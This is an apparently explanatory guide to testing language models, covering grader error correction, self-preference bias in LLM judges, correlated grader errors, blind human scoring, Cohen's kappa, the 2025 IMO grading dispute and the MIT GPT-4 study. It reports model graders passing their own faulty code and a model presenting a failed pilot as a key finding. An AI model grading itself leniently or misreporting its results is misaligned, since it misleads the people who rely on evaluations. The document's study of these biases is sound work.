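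The rates can also differ between models. Suppose two models each answer 80% of the items correctly, but the first follows the requested format better, so the grader accepts 95% of its right answers and only 80% of the second's. If the grader also accepts 5% of wrong answers from both, the models will score 77% and 65%. Applying the same correction to both scores would leave a gap of about 14 points between two equally accurate models, so the tester needs to check a sample of answers from each.

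## When the grader is itself a language model

Testers use model graders for explanations and other answers that a fixed rule can't score well, largely because human graders are expensive. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human scoring would have cost $5,000–7,500. Using a model adds the risk that it is grading its own work, as it was in *Numberwang*.

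### Three ways to ask for a grade

Suppose the bridge puzzle asks for an explanation as well as a number. A tester can put the question to a model grader in three ways:

- In a pairwise choice, the grader sees two explanations and picks the better one or declares a tie.
- With a score on a scale, it sees one explanation and gives it, say, 7 out of 10.
- With yes-or-no criteria, often called a rubric, it answers narrow questions, such as whether the explanation sends the two slowest walkers across together.

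A grader's choice between two answers can depend on which comes first, so careful testers run each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. Scores on a scale are hard to compare, since one grader's 7 may be another's 5. Yes-or-no criteria avoid both problems and look most like a fixed rule.

Grading by a language model is not mechanical, even if the prompt never changes, because the model makes a new judgement about each answer. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o Mini as its grader with the randomness setting at zero and a fixed seed, which should make the output repeatable. The scores still varied from run to run. Graders from three companies also gave scores that differed enough to affect the ranking of the tested models.

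### Twenty times as lenient with its own code

Pombal, Rei and Martins tested whether yes-or-no criteria prevent self-preference in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (April 2026). They had 12 models answer the same prompts and then grade one another's answers and their own. In two of the tests, a program could verify every criterion, so the researchers knew which verdicts were wrong. One, IFEval, checks whether a model follows instructions such as "no commas". The other, LiveCodeBench, sets programming problems, and the grader had to decide from the code alone whether it would pass each of 5,685 unit tests.

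Even on IFEval's simple criteria, the graders' verdicts were right only 81% to 91% of the time, which is a strong reason to use a program whenever one can check the criteria.

To measure self-preference, the researchers looked only at answers that had failed a criterion and calculated

ratio = share of its own failures that the grader passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

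Models from the grader's own family don't count as unrelated. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. As a grader on LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct.

An invented example shows how those two seemingly incompatible figures can both be correct. A grader marks 1,000 answers, 100 of its own and 900 from nine unrelated models.

| | Its own answers | Other models' answers |
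|---|---|---|
| Answers marked | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 450 |
| Wrong answers that it passes | 2 | 9 |
| Share of wrong answers that it passes | 40% | 2% |

The ratio is 40 ÷ 2 = 20. If the grader also rejects 19 right answers, it makes 30 grading mistakes in all, for an accuracy of 97%. The bias barely affects accuracy because the grader could mark its own mistakes as correct in only five of the 1,000 answers.

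GPT-5's real figures were similar. It passed 128 of its own 337 failures (38%), compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models. Those 128 verdicts would add about two points to its score over the 5,685 tests, while the same kind of mistake would add less than half a point to the average unrelated model's score. If a model rarely fails, a ratio of 20 can therefore make only a fairly small difference to its final score.

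GPT-5 was also an extreme case. The other 11 ratios on LiveCodeBench ranged from 0.8 to 6, and no model's ratio was above 1.5 on IFEval. A ratio near 1 doesn't make a model a good grader, either. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had a ratio of 1.03 on IFEval because it approved nearly everything, including 141 of its 143 failed responses.

Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, using only the unit tests that both had failed, and found that GPT-5 was between 5 and 12 times as likely to pass its own faulty code. This comparison addresses the objection that a strong model's mistakes are subtler than a weak model's, so any grader would miss more of them. The most likely explanation may be that a model that misreads a problem when writing the code misreads it in the same way when grading it. This would inflate the model's score even though it would not be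 favouritism in the ordinary sense.

### Medical answers and panels

The researchers then used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people, many of them subjective. Because no program can determine the right verdicts for these conversations, they used the majority vote of five large models as a reference. After adjusting for each grader's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 points too many out of 100, GPT-5 gave itself between four and five too many, and Llama 4 Maverick scored itself about right.

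These figures probably make the bias look smaller than it is, because the reference they depend on is a group of models that includes one from each family. When the researchers removed the GPT model from the reference, GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.5 to 1.7.

A panel of five graders, one from each family, reduced the bias on LiveCodeBench but didn't eliminate it. The ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20 to 4 when a majority vote replaced GPT-5's single verdicts. The panel made no clear difference on IFEval, where the bias was already smaller. Its effect was limited partly because the five graders tended to pass the same faulty answers, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make.

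### Better work or a kinder grader

On tests without verifiable answers, self-preference is easy to confuse with quality. A model that gives itself the top score may be biased, or it may have written the best answers.

In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5 72B compared its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B and chose its own 52.3% of the time. Llama judged the same pairs and chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so Qwen looks slightly biased towards its own answers. But the combined verdict of three other models favoured Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, and by that standard Qwen slightly underrated them.

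Both explanations can be true at once. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* by Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), OpenAI's o1 wrote feedback on students' programming answers. Three researchers rated this feedback higher on average than feedback from nine teaching assistants, and o1 rated its own feedback higher than the researchers did.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two by collecting human scores for the same answers. In simplified form, their equation is

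grader's score = b × human score + c (for the grader's own answers only)

Here b measures how closely the grader follows human opinion, and c is the bonus it adds to its own answers. In the paper's example, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the grader gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

The next table keeps those values and changes only the quality of the grader's own answers. People give the other models' answers an average of 0.6, so the grader always gives them 0.48.

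| Human score for the grader's own answers | Grader's score for them | Apparent lead over the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.41 |

The bonus is 0.25 in every row, but someone who saw only the grader's scores would find almost no bias in the first row and greatly overestimate it in the last.

The full equation also accounts for each grader's strictness and for a bonus to models from its own family. The researchers applied it to nine models' answers to 596 prompts, and three trained people scored every answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, GPT and Claude graders overrated answers from other models in their families, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. These biases were small, but so were the differences between good models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 0.02 apart, roughly the size of the bias.

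The method assumes that, apart from self-preference, the grader scores answers the same way people do. If a grader scores long answers higher than people do, and also writes long answers, the estimate of self-preference will include the effect of length. The researchers checked for this by adding length to the equation, and their estimates hardly changed.

### A bias that followed the label

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict Pombal's. To remove writing style from the comparison, the researchers had ten models choose ingredients for stories without writing the stories. Each model chose 20 ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and did so 30 times. All ten then graded the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which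 model had made each one.

Seven of the ten graders scored their own selections higher, on average, than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, averaging 4.9 for its own selections and 3.8 for the rest, but nearly every other grader also put Kimi's selections among the best. The average self-preference was 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each grader, and excluded two graders that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores.

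With those two graders included, the same calculation gave 0.18 points, so the result depends on whether they are excluded. The researchers therefore ran a further analysis of all ten graders that let the bias differ from one to another. They found no significant self-preference on average, but considerable variation between graders. An average near zero is consistent with some graders favouring themselves and others doing the opposite, so it offers little reassurance to a tester who plans to use just one.

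In a second experiment, the prompt labelled each selection as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. Selections labelled as the grader's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, regardless of their true source, and all ten graders showed a gap in that direction. Most graders raised the scores of work labelled as their own and also lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's.

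The effect also appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score.

### Style, recognition and the kind of task

The studies differ in how much an answer reveals about its author. Code and prose have a style, but Chae's answers were selections of ready-made sentences, so only the pattern of choices could identify the model. A simple program could match these selections to the right model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but the graders may not have noticed so faint a signal.

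Pombal and colleagues tested recognition by asking nine of their models whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for a grader's own code was 1.9 when it recognized the code as its own and 0.7 when it didn't. The difference was much smaller on the other two tests. Style seems to matter too. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite all the answers in one style, the excess rate at which Llama 3.1 8B chose its own answers fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

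*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a November study of medical answers, found that every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders ranked it. Telling graders who wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%, though it should have increased the bias if recognition were the whole explanation. A full medical answer may reveal who wrote it even without a label, which would explain why hiding the names didn't help, but not why revealing them helped slightly.

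The kind of task probably matters too. A grader can repeat its own earlier factual mistakes in programming or medicine, but not when judging Chae's story ingredients, which have no right answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of strong models' preference for their own answers was justified by the answers being better, and that harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions the grader had answered badly.

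A grader that can't answer a question may choose wrongly no matter who wrote the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by comparing a grader's votes for its own answers with its votes for another model's answers in the same situation. Only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant, so much of the older evidence may reflect poor grading of hard questions rather than self-preference. GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench still counts as evidence of self-preference, however, because GPT-5 favoured its own code even on unit tests that it and the other model had both failed.

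These studies suggest that self-preference varies with the grader and the task, and that some of it remains when graders aren't told who wrote what. A tester can't assume that a particular grader is free of it, and can't correct for it with a figure from someone else's test.

### Graders that agree and are wrong

A common way to validate a model grader is to show that a second model gives similar marks. This is weak evidence, because both may be wrong for the same reason.

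A June 2026 study by Contreras, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, shows how that could happen. Contreras had 25 models describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire, then collected samples of their actual behaviour. People rated some of the samples, and model graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rated all of them, except that no grader rated its own company's models. One of the five traits was responsiveness, which roughly means being an adaptable and engaged assistant. On that trait, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the model graders' ratings but only 0.18 with people's.

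The graders and the models they graded may share a standard for what makes a good assistant, and people may not share it. Comparing the three graders with one another could not have revealed this, since all three would have applied the same standard. But the result concerns one trait out of five, and Contreras calls it suggestive. With only 25 models, the difference could be due to chance.

The evidence from questions with known answers is stronger. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. Errors were about as closely correlated between graders from different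 companies as between graders from the same one.

Even a unanimous panel can be wrong fairly often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine graders judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their unanimous verdicts matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the graders had made their mistakes independently. The best single grader did at least as well as the whole panel.

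Adding a different kind of grader has limited benefit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a separate type of grading system, and found that the two types tended to be wrong in the same places. Hossain and colleagues did make the errors more independent by adding five weaker models to six leading ones, which raised the equivalent number of independent graders from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker models made more mistakes, and the mixed panel of 11 was slightly less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok on their own.

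### Choosing and checking a grader

The tested model and its relatives should never be the only graders. Relatives matter because GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to pass faulty code from GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, as from unrelated models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests using one family of models only for grading, but warns that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias. Choosing the most capable model as the grader is not a substitute, because when Yang and colleagues compared 20 models on pairs of answers of about equal quality, the more capable ones were often no less biased. Having graders judge qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

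The tester should also hide the source of every answer by removing names and starting a new conversation for each grade. If a model grades its reply in the same conversation, the context reveals whose reply it is. The medical study suggests that hiding the source may achieve little, but it takes almost no effort and prevents the label effect that Chae and colleagues found.

If the test needs more than one grader, they should come from different model families. The answers they disagree on are sensible ones to send to a human scorer, though their agreement proves little. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, people also disagreed more often about the answers on which the model graders disagreed.

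People also need to mark a random sample of the answers on which the graders agreed, because any mistakes the graders share will be among them. The same riddle test shows why overall agreement with people isn't enough. Its graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with only about 5% of ordinary correct answers. A model that solves puzzles in unusual ways would lose marks under such a grader, so the sample should include plenty of unexpected answers.

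A smaller bias takes a larger sample to detect. In GPT-5's marking of its own code, roughly 2.3% of the passes were mistakes. A person who checked 60 of those passes at random would find one or two mistakes on average, and none about a quarter of the time. If 10% of the passes were mistakes, the chance of finding none would be only 0.2%. A check of 60 answers can therefore rule out a large bias but not a two-point one, and a tester who wants to claim a two-point lead needs to check several hundred.

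In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose choosing a grader by running automated checks for missing scores and family bias, then having experts do a blind check. They tried the procedure on an AI coach for dental hygiene students and found no family bias. They describe their findings as preliminary because no dental hygiene expert had yet marked the answers. Someone with only 20 puzzles can skip the automated checks and have a person mark every answer.

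## Bringing in independent scorers

Someone other than the puzzle-writer should mark those 20 answers. Another person is still needed if a program does the marking. The program gives the same marks whoever runs it, but people write the answer key, choose the rule that finds the answer in each reply, decide which replies to leave out, and copy the result into a report.

### What the program leaves to its owner

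Suppose a tester runs 50 puzzles and her program marks 36 answers correct, or 72%. Four of the failures are replies cut off by the output limit, and excluding them raises the score to 36 out of 46, or 78%. She then notices two replies that gave the right answer in the wrong place, and loosens the extraction rule to accept them, which raises the score to 38 out of 46, or 83%. The program worked correctly, and she could defend both changes. A scoring plan fixed in advance should prevent such changes, but readers would have to trust that she followed it.

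The program also can't stop her from misreporting its output. She would most likely do this by mistake, for example by copying the score from a tuning run because two files have similar names, but readers of the report couldn't tell that score from an invented one. OpenAI gives a related reason for using outside assessors, saying that they help protect a company against "self-confirmation".

### Four levels of independence

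An outsider can take on more or less of the work, and each arrangement catches different faults.

| Scorer | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague who re-runs the grading script on the raw logs | Wrong totals, missing runs, undeclared exclusions | A wrong answer in the key |
| A scorer who knows neither the source of the answers nor the tester's hypothesis | Leniency towards a favoured model | Mistakes in the key or the marking rules |
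| A scorer who writes the key separately | Wrong keys, ambiguous puzzles | Discarded runs |
| An outside body free to publish | Any of these, if it checks for them | Anything the tester doesn't hand over |

The re-run takes the least work, often less than an afternoon. The colleague needs the logs as the harness saved them, not a spreadsheet the tester made from them. She should count the runs before she grades anything. If the plan lists 50 puzzles with one run each, the logs should contain 50 final runs, and the provider's usage records should not show many unexplained calls. This check may not work if the runs are poorly organised, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that such runs can lead to conclusions nobody else can verify. A colleague at the same company has a stake in the result, so she isn't strictly an independent scorer, but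 that matters less here than elsewhere because counting runs leaves little room for opinion.

Blind scoring matters most when scoring requires judgement, but it also helps in a mechanically graded test when someone must decide, for example, whether a garbled reply counts. The tester gives each answer a random number, removes names and other clues to its source, and doesn't tell the scorer what she hopes to find. She can check the blinding afterwards by asking the scorer to guess where each answer came from. If half of 50 answers came from a model and half from people, a scorer who was only guessing would get 35 or more right about three times in a thousand, so a score that high is strong evidence that the blinding failed.

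The second person writes a separate key by solving the puzzles without seeing the first key or any of the model's answers. If each person gets 5% of puzzles wrong, independently of the other, their keys will differ on about two puzzles out of 20, and they can settle those before grading starts. But if both make the same mistake, such as assuming that the famous bridge trick always works, comparing the keys won't reveal it.

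It matters that an outside body is free to publish, because a scorer who needs permission can find a serious fault that readers never hear about. If the body also holds the test items, as NIST does with sealed test data, the tester loses most of her chances to influence the score. But outside reviewers can judge only the information available to them. Epoch AI reviews other people's benchmarks and publishes its verdicts. In *The Epoch Brief* in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that it had graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked enough information to judge four others.

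### Marking answers that need judgement

Suppose the tester wants 50 explanations of scheduling puzzles marked as pass or fail. A single scorer, even a blind one, may be unusually strict or careless, and nobody could tell from her marks alone. If two people score the same explanations, the tester can at least measure how much the marks depend on the scorer.

1. She writes a rubric, with help from experts in the subject if she needs it. For the bridge puzzle, an explanation might pass only if its total is right, every crossing is legal, and it says why the two slowest walkers cross together. The rubric should also cover the cases most likely to cause arguments, such as a right total that follows from an illegal crossing.
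2. Both scorers mark ten practice answers that are not part of the test, then compare their marks. If they disagree about what a criterion means, the tester rewrites it. After that the rubric stays fixed.
3. The scorers mark all 50 answers separately, in different random orders and without knowing the source.
4. The tester calculates their agreement before they discuss anything. Once people have talked, they usually agree, and the figure no longer says how clear the rubric was or how hard the answers were to mark.
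5. A third person, also blind, decides the disputed answers.

The third person should get some answers the two scorers agreed on, mixed in with the disputed ones. Then she can't assume that every answer is a borderline case, and she may catch a mistake that both scorers made. She shouldn't know which scorer passed which answer, or she may side with the more senior one.

At three minutes an answer, each scorer needs two and a half hours to mark 50 answers. Marking 5,000 would take each of them 250 hours, which is impractical. In a large test, one person can mark everything while another marks a random sample, and their agreement on the sample shows roughly how often they would agree on the rest.

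### Cohen's kappa

Suppose the two scorers, A and B, give these marks:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| A fails | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 38 | 12 | 50 |

They agree on 42 of the 50 answers, or 84%. That sounds good, but two people who pass most answers will often agree even if they never read them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for this:

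1. A passes 80% of the answers and B passes 76%. If they handed out those passes at random, both would pass an answer 0.80 × 0.76 = 60.8% of the time.
2. Both would fail it 0.20 × 0.24 = 4.8% of the time.
3. Chance agreement is therefore 60.8% + 4.8% = 65.6%.
4. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.656) ÷ (1 − 0.656) = 0.184 ÷ 0.344, or about 0.53.

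A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These scorers had a kappa just over 0.5, which is "moderate" on the scale Landis and Koch published in 1977. That scale is still widely used, though they admitted that its dividing lines were arbitrary. With only 50 answers, the kappa is uncertain, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.83.

The counts in the table are more useful than kappa for finding what went wrong. A and B gave 78 passes between them, and 70 of those (90%) went to answers the other scorer also passed. They gave 22 fails, of which only 14 (64%) matched. The rubric was evidently less clear about what should fail, so the tester should start with the criteria for failing when she revises it for the next test.

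The disputes also limit what she can claim. The third person could in principle pass all eight disputed answers or none of them, so the final score could be anywhere from 70% to 86%, even though A's marks give the model 80% and B's give it 76%.

### High agreement with a low kappa

Kappa can be low even when two scorers rarely disagree. In the last three rows of the next table, they disagree on only four of 50 answers.

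| Both pass | Both fail | Only A passes | Only B passes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 84% | 0.53 |
| 23 | 23 | 2 | 2 | 92% | 0.84 |
| 45 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 92% | 0.29 |
| 46 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 92% | −0.04 |

In the last row, each scorer passes 96% of the answers, so chance alone would produce 92.3% agreement. The observed agreement is slightly lower, at 92%, which makes kappa negative. This doesn't necessarily mean the scorers did a bad job. There were so few poor answers that the test provides almost no evidence of whether they can recognise one. A single answer that both failed would have raised kappa to 0.29.

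A strong model will often produce data like this, so the tester should publish all four counts and not just kappa. To check whether the scorers can spot bad answers, she can add some known to be bad, such as failures by a weaker model, and leave them out of the score.

As with model graders, two scorers can agree and both be wrong, because careful scorers will both follow a rubric that gives the wrong total. Their disagreements do set an upper limit on accuracy. One scorer must be wrong on each of the eight disputed answers, so at least 8 of their 100 marks are wrong, and their average accuracy is at most 92%. Their agreement on the other 42 answers doesn't set a lower limit, since both could be wrong on all of them. To measure accuracy, the tester needs answers whose correct marks she has established in some other way. She can then adjust the score for the scorers' error rates, as she would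 for a program's.

### The same score from two sets of markers

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, who write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems. Both models solved every problem except the sixth, but the companies had the proofs graded in different ways.

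| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | Three former IMO medallists | The IMO's official coordinators |
| Who chose them | OpenAI | The IMO |
| Marking standard | The medallists' own judgement | The criteria used for students |
| Reported score | 35 out of 42 | 35 out of 42 |

In the contest itself, the leaders of each national team propose marks for their own students, and the coordinators check these marks against the same standard for every country. The coordinators therefore had experience marking that year's papers and had nothing to gain from a high score for Google's model.

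OpenAI said that its three medallists had marked each proof independently and that it had finalised the scores once they were unanimous. This was much better than having its own researchers mark the proofs, and it resembles double scoring. But the announcement gave only the final marks, so readers wouldn't know if one medallist had first given a proof six points and then changed her mind.

One lost point would have put OpenAI's model below the gold medal threshold, which was exactly 35. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind argued that nobody could claim a medal without marking to the official guidelines, which the organisers had not made public. He worked for OpenAI's rival, but he was right about the medal. Competent mathematicians can disagree about whether a skipped step should lose a point, and only the official guidelines settle how the IMO would have treated it. The claim that the model had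 solved five very hard problems was much easier to verify, because OpenAI published the proofs and any mathematician can check whether a proof is correct without a marking scheme.

Official marking didn't make Google's result fully independent. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score, but the IMO said it couldn't validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used or whether people had helped. The coordinators marked the proofs they received and couldn't know how many other attempts a company had made.

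### Epoch AI marks work from its own office

Many useful tasks have no official markers, and the people who do them for a living know them best. In Hong's November 2026 study, Epoch AI graded the work of six models by hand, and none met its standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason not to leave this kind of grading to a model.

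An earlier round in October used 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explained that a score was the share of rubric items the work met, and that only 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%. The items they met may have been the easier ones, so this doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in that round if an employee had submitted it.

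Epoch owned the tasks, set the standard and did the scoring, so this was a self-administered test by the definition used for the puzzle-writer. Epoch had a good reason to do the scoring itself. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A scorer who had never run such an experiment might have credited the model with an interesting result.

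People who judge whether software can do their own jobs have a stake in the result, and they may be strict about points of house style that an outside client wouldn't notice. If Epoch was equally strict with every model, all the scores would be lower, but Fable would probably still be ahead. Strictness matters more for the claim that no model met the standard, because one unreasonable rubric item is enough to keep a score below 100%.

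The choice of tasks also affects that claim. In October, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing tasks that a model can do makes sense for a test meant to track what models still can't do, but the remaining tasks will tend to show that models can't do anything well enough. Adding one perfect score to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average only to 68%, but it would change the claim from "no tasks" to "one task".

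Epoch's staff could mark the work alongside someone from another research group, with neither scorer knowing who or what had produced it. This would be fairly easy to do, and it would keep the staff's expertise while reducing the influence of their stake in the result. Some of the pieces should be finished work by Epoch employees. If those also scored below 100%, full marks would require more than the employees deliver in their own work.

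### Who may publish what

Large AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators mostly study safety, not reasoning, but their work raises the same question of whether the company can prevent the publication of unwelcome results.

Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026. Six METR staff members have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

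OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, and the terms differ between them. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, will publish two reports. According to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect those conclusions. It can't publish anything it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it.

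Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has editorial control over its report and takes no payment from OpenAI. But under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report, including those results, goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

These are better terms than OpenAI used to offer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company said that results from pre-release testing were confidential or needed its approval, and that it had the final say over the content of its system cards. On paper, METR's rights at Anthropic are still stronger than Transluce's at OpenAI, because narrow redactions of details withhold less than a ban on the whole subject of internal models.

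The right to publish is also less useful to an evaluator who has little access. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and can choose which staff they talk to. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, but it will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how much the limits mattered.

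The puzzle-writer can settle the terms with her scorer in one email before marking starts. The scorer gets the complete logs and may publish her score and any faults she finds without asking for approval. The puzzle-writer agrees to report the scorer's score next to her own, even if it is lower.

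## Judging a finished test that lacks these controls

Most readers first see a test after it is finished, when they can't change the plan, choose the scorer or add a human baseline. Often they have only a post or a paper with a score in its title. They can still judge how much of the claim to believe, and the first checks take only minutes.

### An order of inspection

The cheapest checks come first, and a reader can stop as soon as one of them sinks the claim.

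1. Restate the claim narrowly, with the model version, the number of items and the number of runs. "AI can't plan" may turn out to mean that one model failed one puzzle once.
2. Read the raw answers, including some passes. If the tester hasn't published them, ask for them or run a few of the items on the same model.
3. Re-score a sample, solving each item before looking at the key. If there are only 20 answers, re-score them all.
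4. Look for the number of attempts and exclusions. Phrases such as "after refining the prompt" or "among valid responses" are worth following up, as is any difference between the number of items described and the number scored.
5. Check the comparison group, if there is one, and whether it had the same items and conditions.
6. Ask which missing control could reverse the conclusion. A human baseline couldn't reverse the claim that one model beat another, for example, so its absence doesn't matter there.

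The second step often changes what a score seems to mean. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the model scored 30% with one of the long prompts, answering the car wash question correctly in six of 20 runs. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash. Five other answers mentioned it but still didn't pass. In one case the model opened with "Short answer: Walk" and then worked through the situation correctly, but it had already given its recommendation.

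Re-scoring the answers matters just as much. Jo's first grading program for the earlier car wash study searched only for the words "walk" and "drive". It classed every answer that discussed both options as ambiguous, so every prompt scored 0%. Jo replaced it with a program that searched for recommendations, such as "should drive", and one of the prompts then scored 17 out of 20. Jo was right to change the program after seeing the results, but readers need the answers to be sure of that.

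### Which way each gap moves the score

A missing control doesn't always flatter the model.

| Gap | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Unreported attempts or prompts, with the best one reported | Raises it |
| Failures dropped after the run | Raises it |
| Items or answers that the model has already seen | Raises it |
| A lenient grader, or a model grading itself | Raises it |
| Unsolvable items or wrong keys | Lowers it |
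| A grader that rejects unusual formats | Lowers it |
| A poor prompt, reasoning switched off or a low output limit | Lowers it |
| Items kept because a model failed them | Lowers it |
| One scenario, one run or one model | Either |
| No human baseline, or the wrong people | None, but the score may look better or worse than it is |

The first two rows assume that the tester hopes for a high score. The same gaps can lower the score if the tester wants to show that models can't reason, since they may stop at the first prompt that fails or drop the puzzles that the model solved. So it helps to know what the tester was hoping to find. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly notes that evaluators can underestimate a model if they do too little elicitation, and can overfit to the test if they do it badly.

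If two missing controls bias a score in opposite directions, the biases cancel out only if they are the same size. Usually nobody knows their sizes, so the range of possible scores is wider.

### A perfect score at MIT

*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 15 June 2023) reported that GPT-4 achieved a perfect score on university exam and homework questions in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). The 288 test questions, none of which depended on images, came from a collection of 4,550 questions from 30 courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). GPT-4 answered the questions and also graded its own answers against the official solutions.

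The paper gave the score after each addition to the method.

| Method | Score on 288 questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 90% |
| Adding worked examples | 93% |
| Adding step-by-step reasoning | 95% |
| Adding self-critique | 97% |
| Adding "expert" roles | 100% |

The researchers applied each addition only to questions that hadn't yet received full marks, and never retested the others. The score could therefore rise but not fall, even if an addition made the model worse, so the test isn't the comparison of five methods it appears to be. A reader could have worked this out from the paper without seeing any code, and could also have seen that the model was marking its own work.

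Three final-year MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, came across the paper the next day, while it was spreading on Twitter. In *What follows is a critical analysis*, they recall doubting the method within an hour and the questions themselves within two. The fullest account here of their detailed findings is a Chinese news report, 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023).

At least 10 of the 288 questions had no possible answer. One was a variation on "problem 2" that didn't include problem 2, another needed a computer terminal that GPT-4 didn't have, and a third was a statement with no question in it. A model that answered every other question correctly would have scored at most 278 out of 288, or 96.5%. GPT-4's perfect score was therefore evidence of a fault in the test, and anyone with the question file could have found this out by reading the questions, without running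 a model.

The students then looked for the fault and found several.

| Fault | Extent | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable questions | At least 10 of 288 | Lowers an honest score |
| Duplicate questions | 14 of 288 | Either |
| Worked examples almost identical to the question, with solutions | Many questions | Raises the score |
| Retries until the grader was satisfied | Up to 15 graded answers per question | Raises the score |
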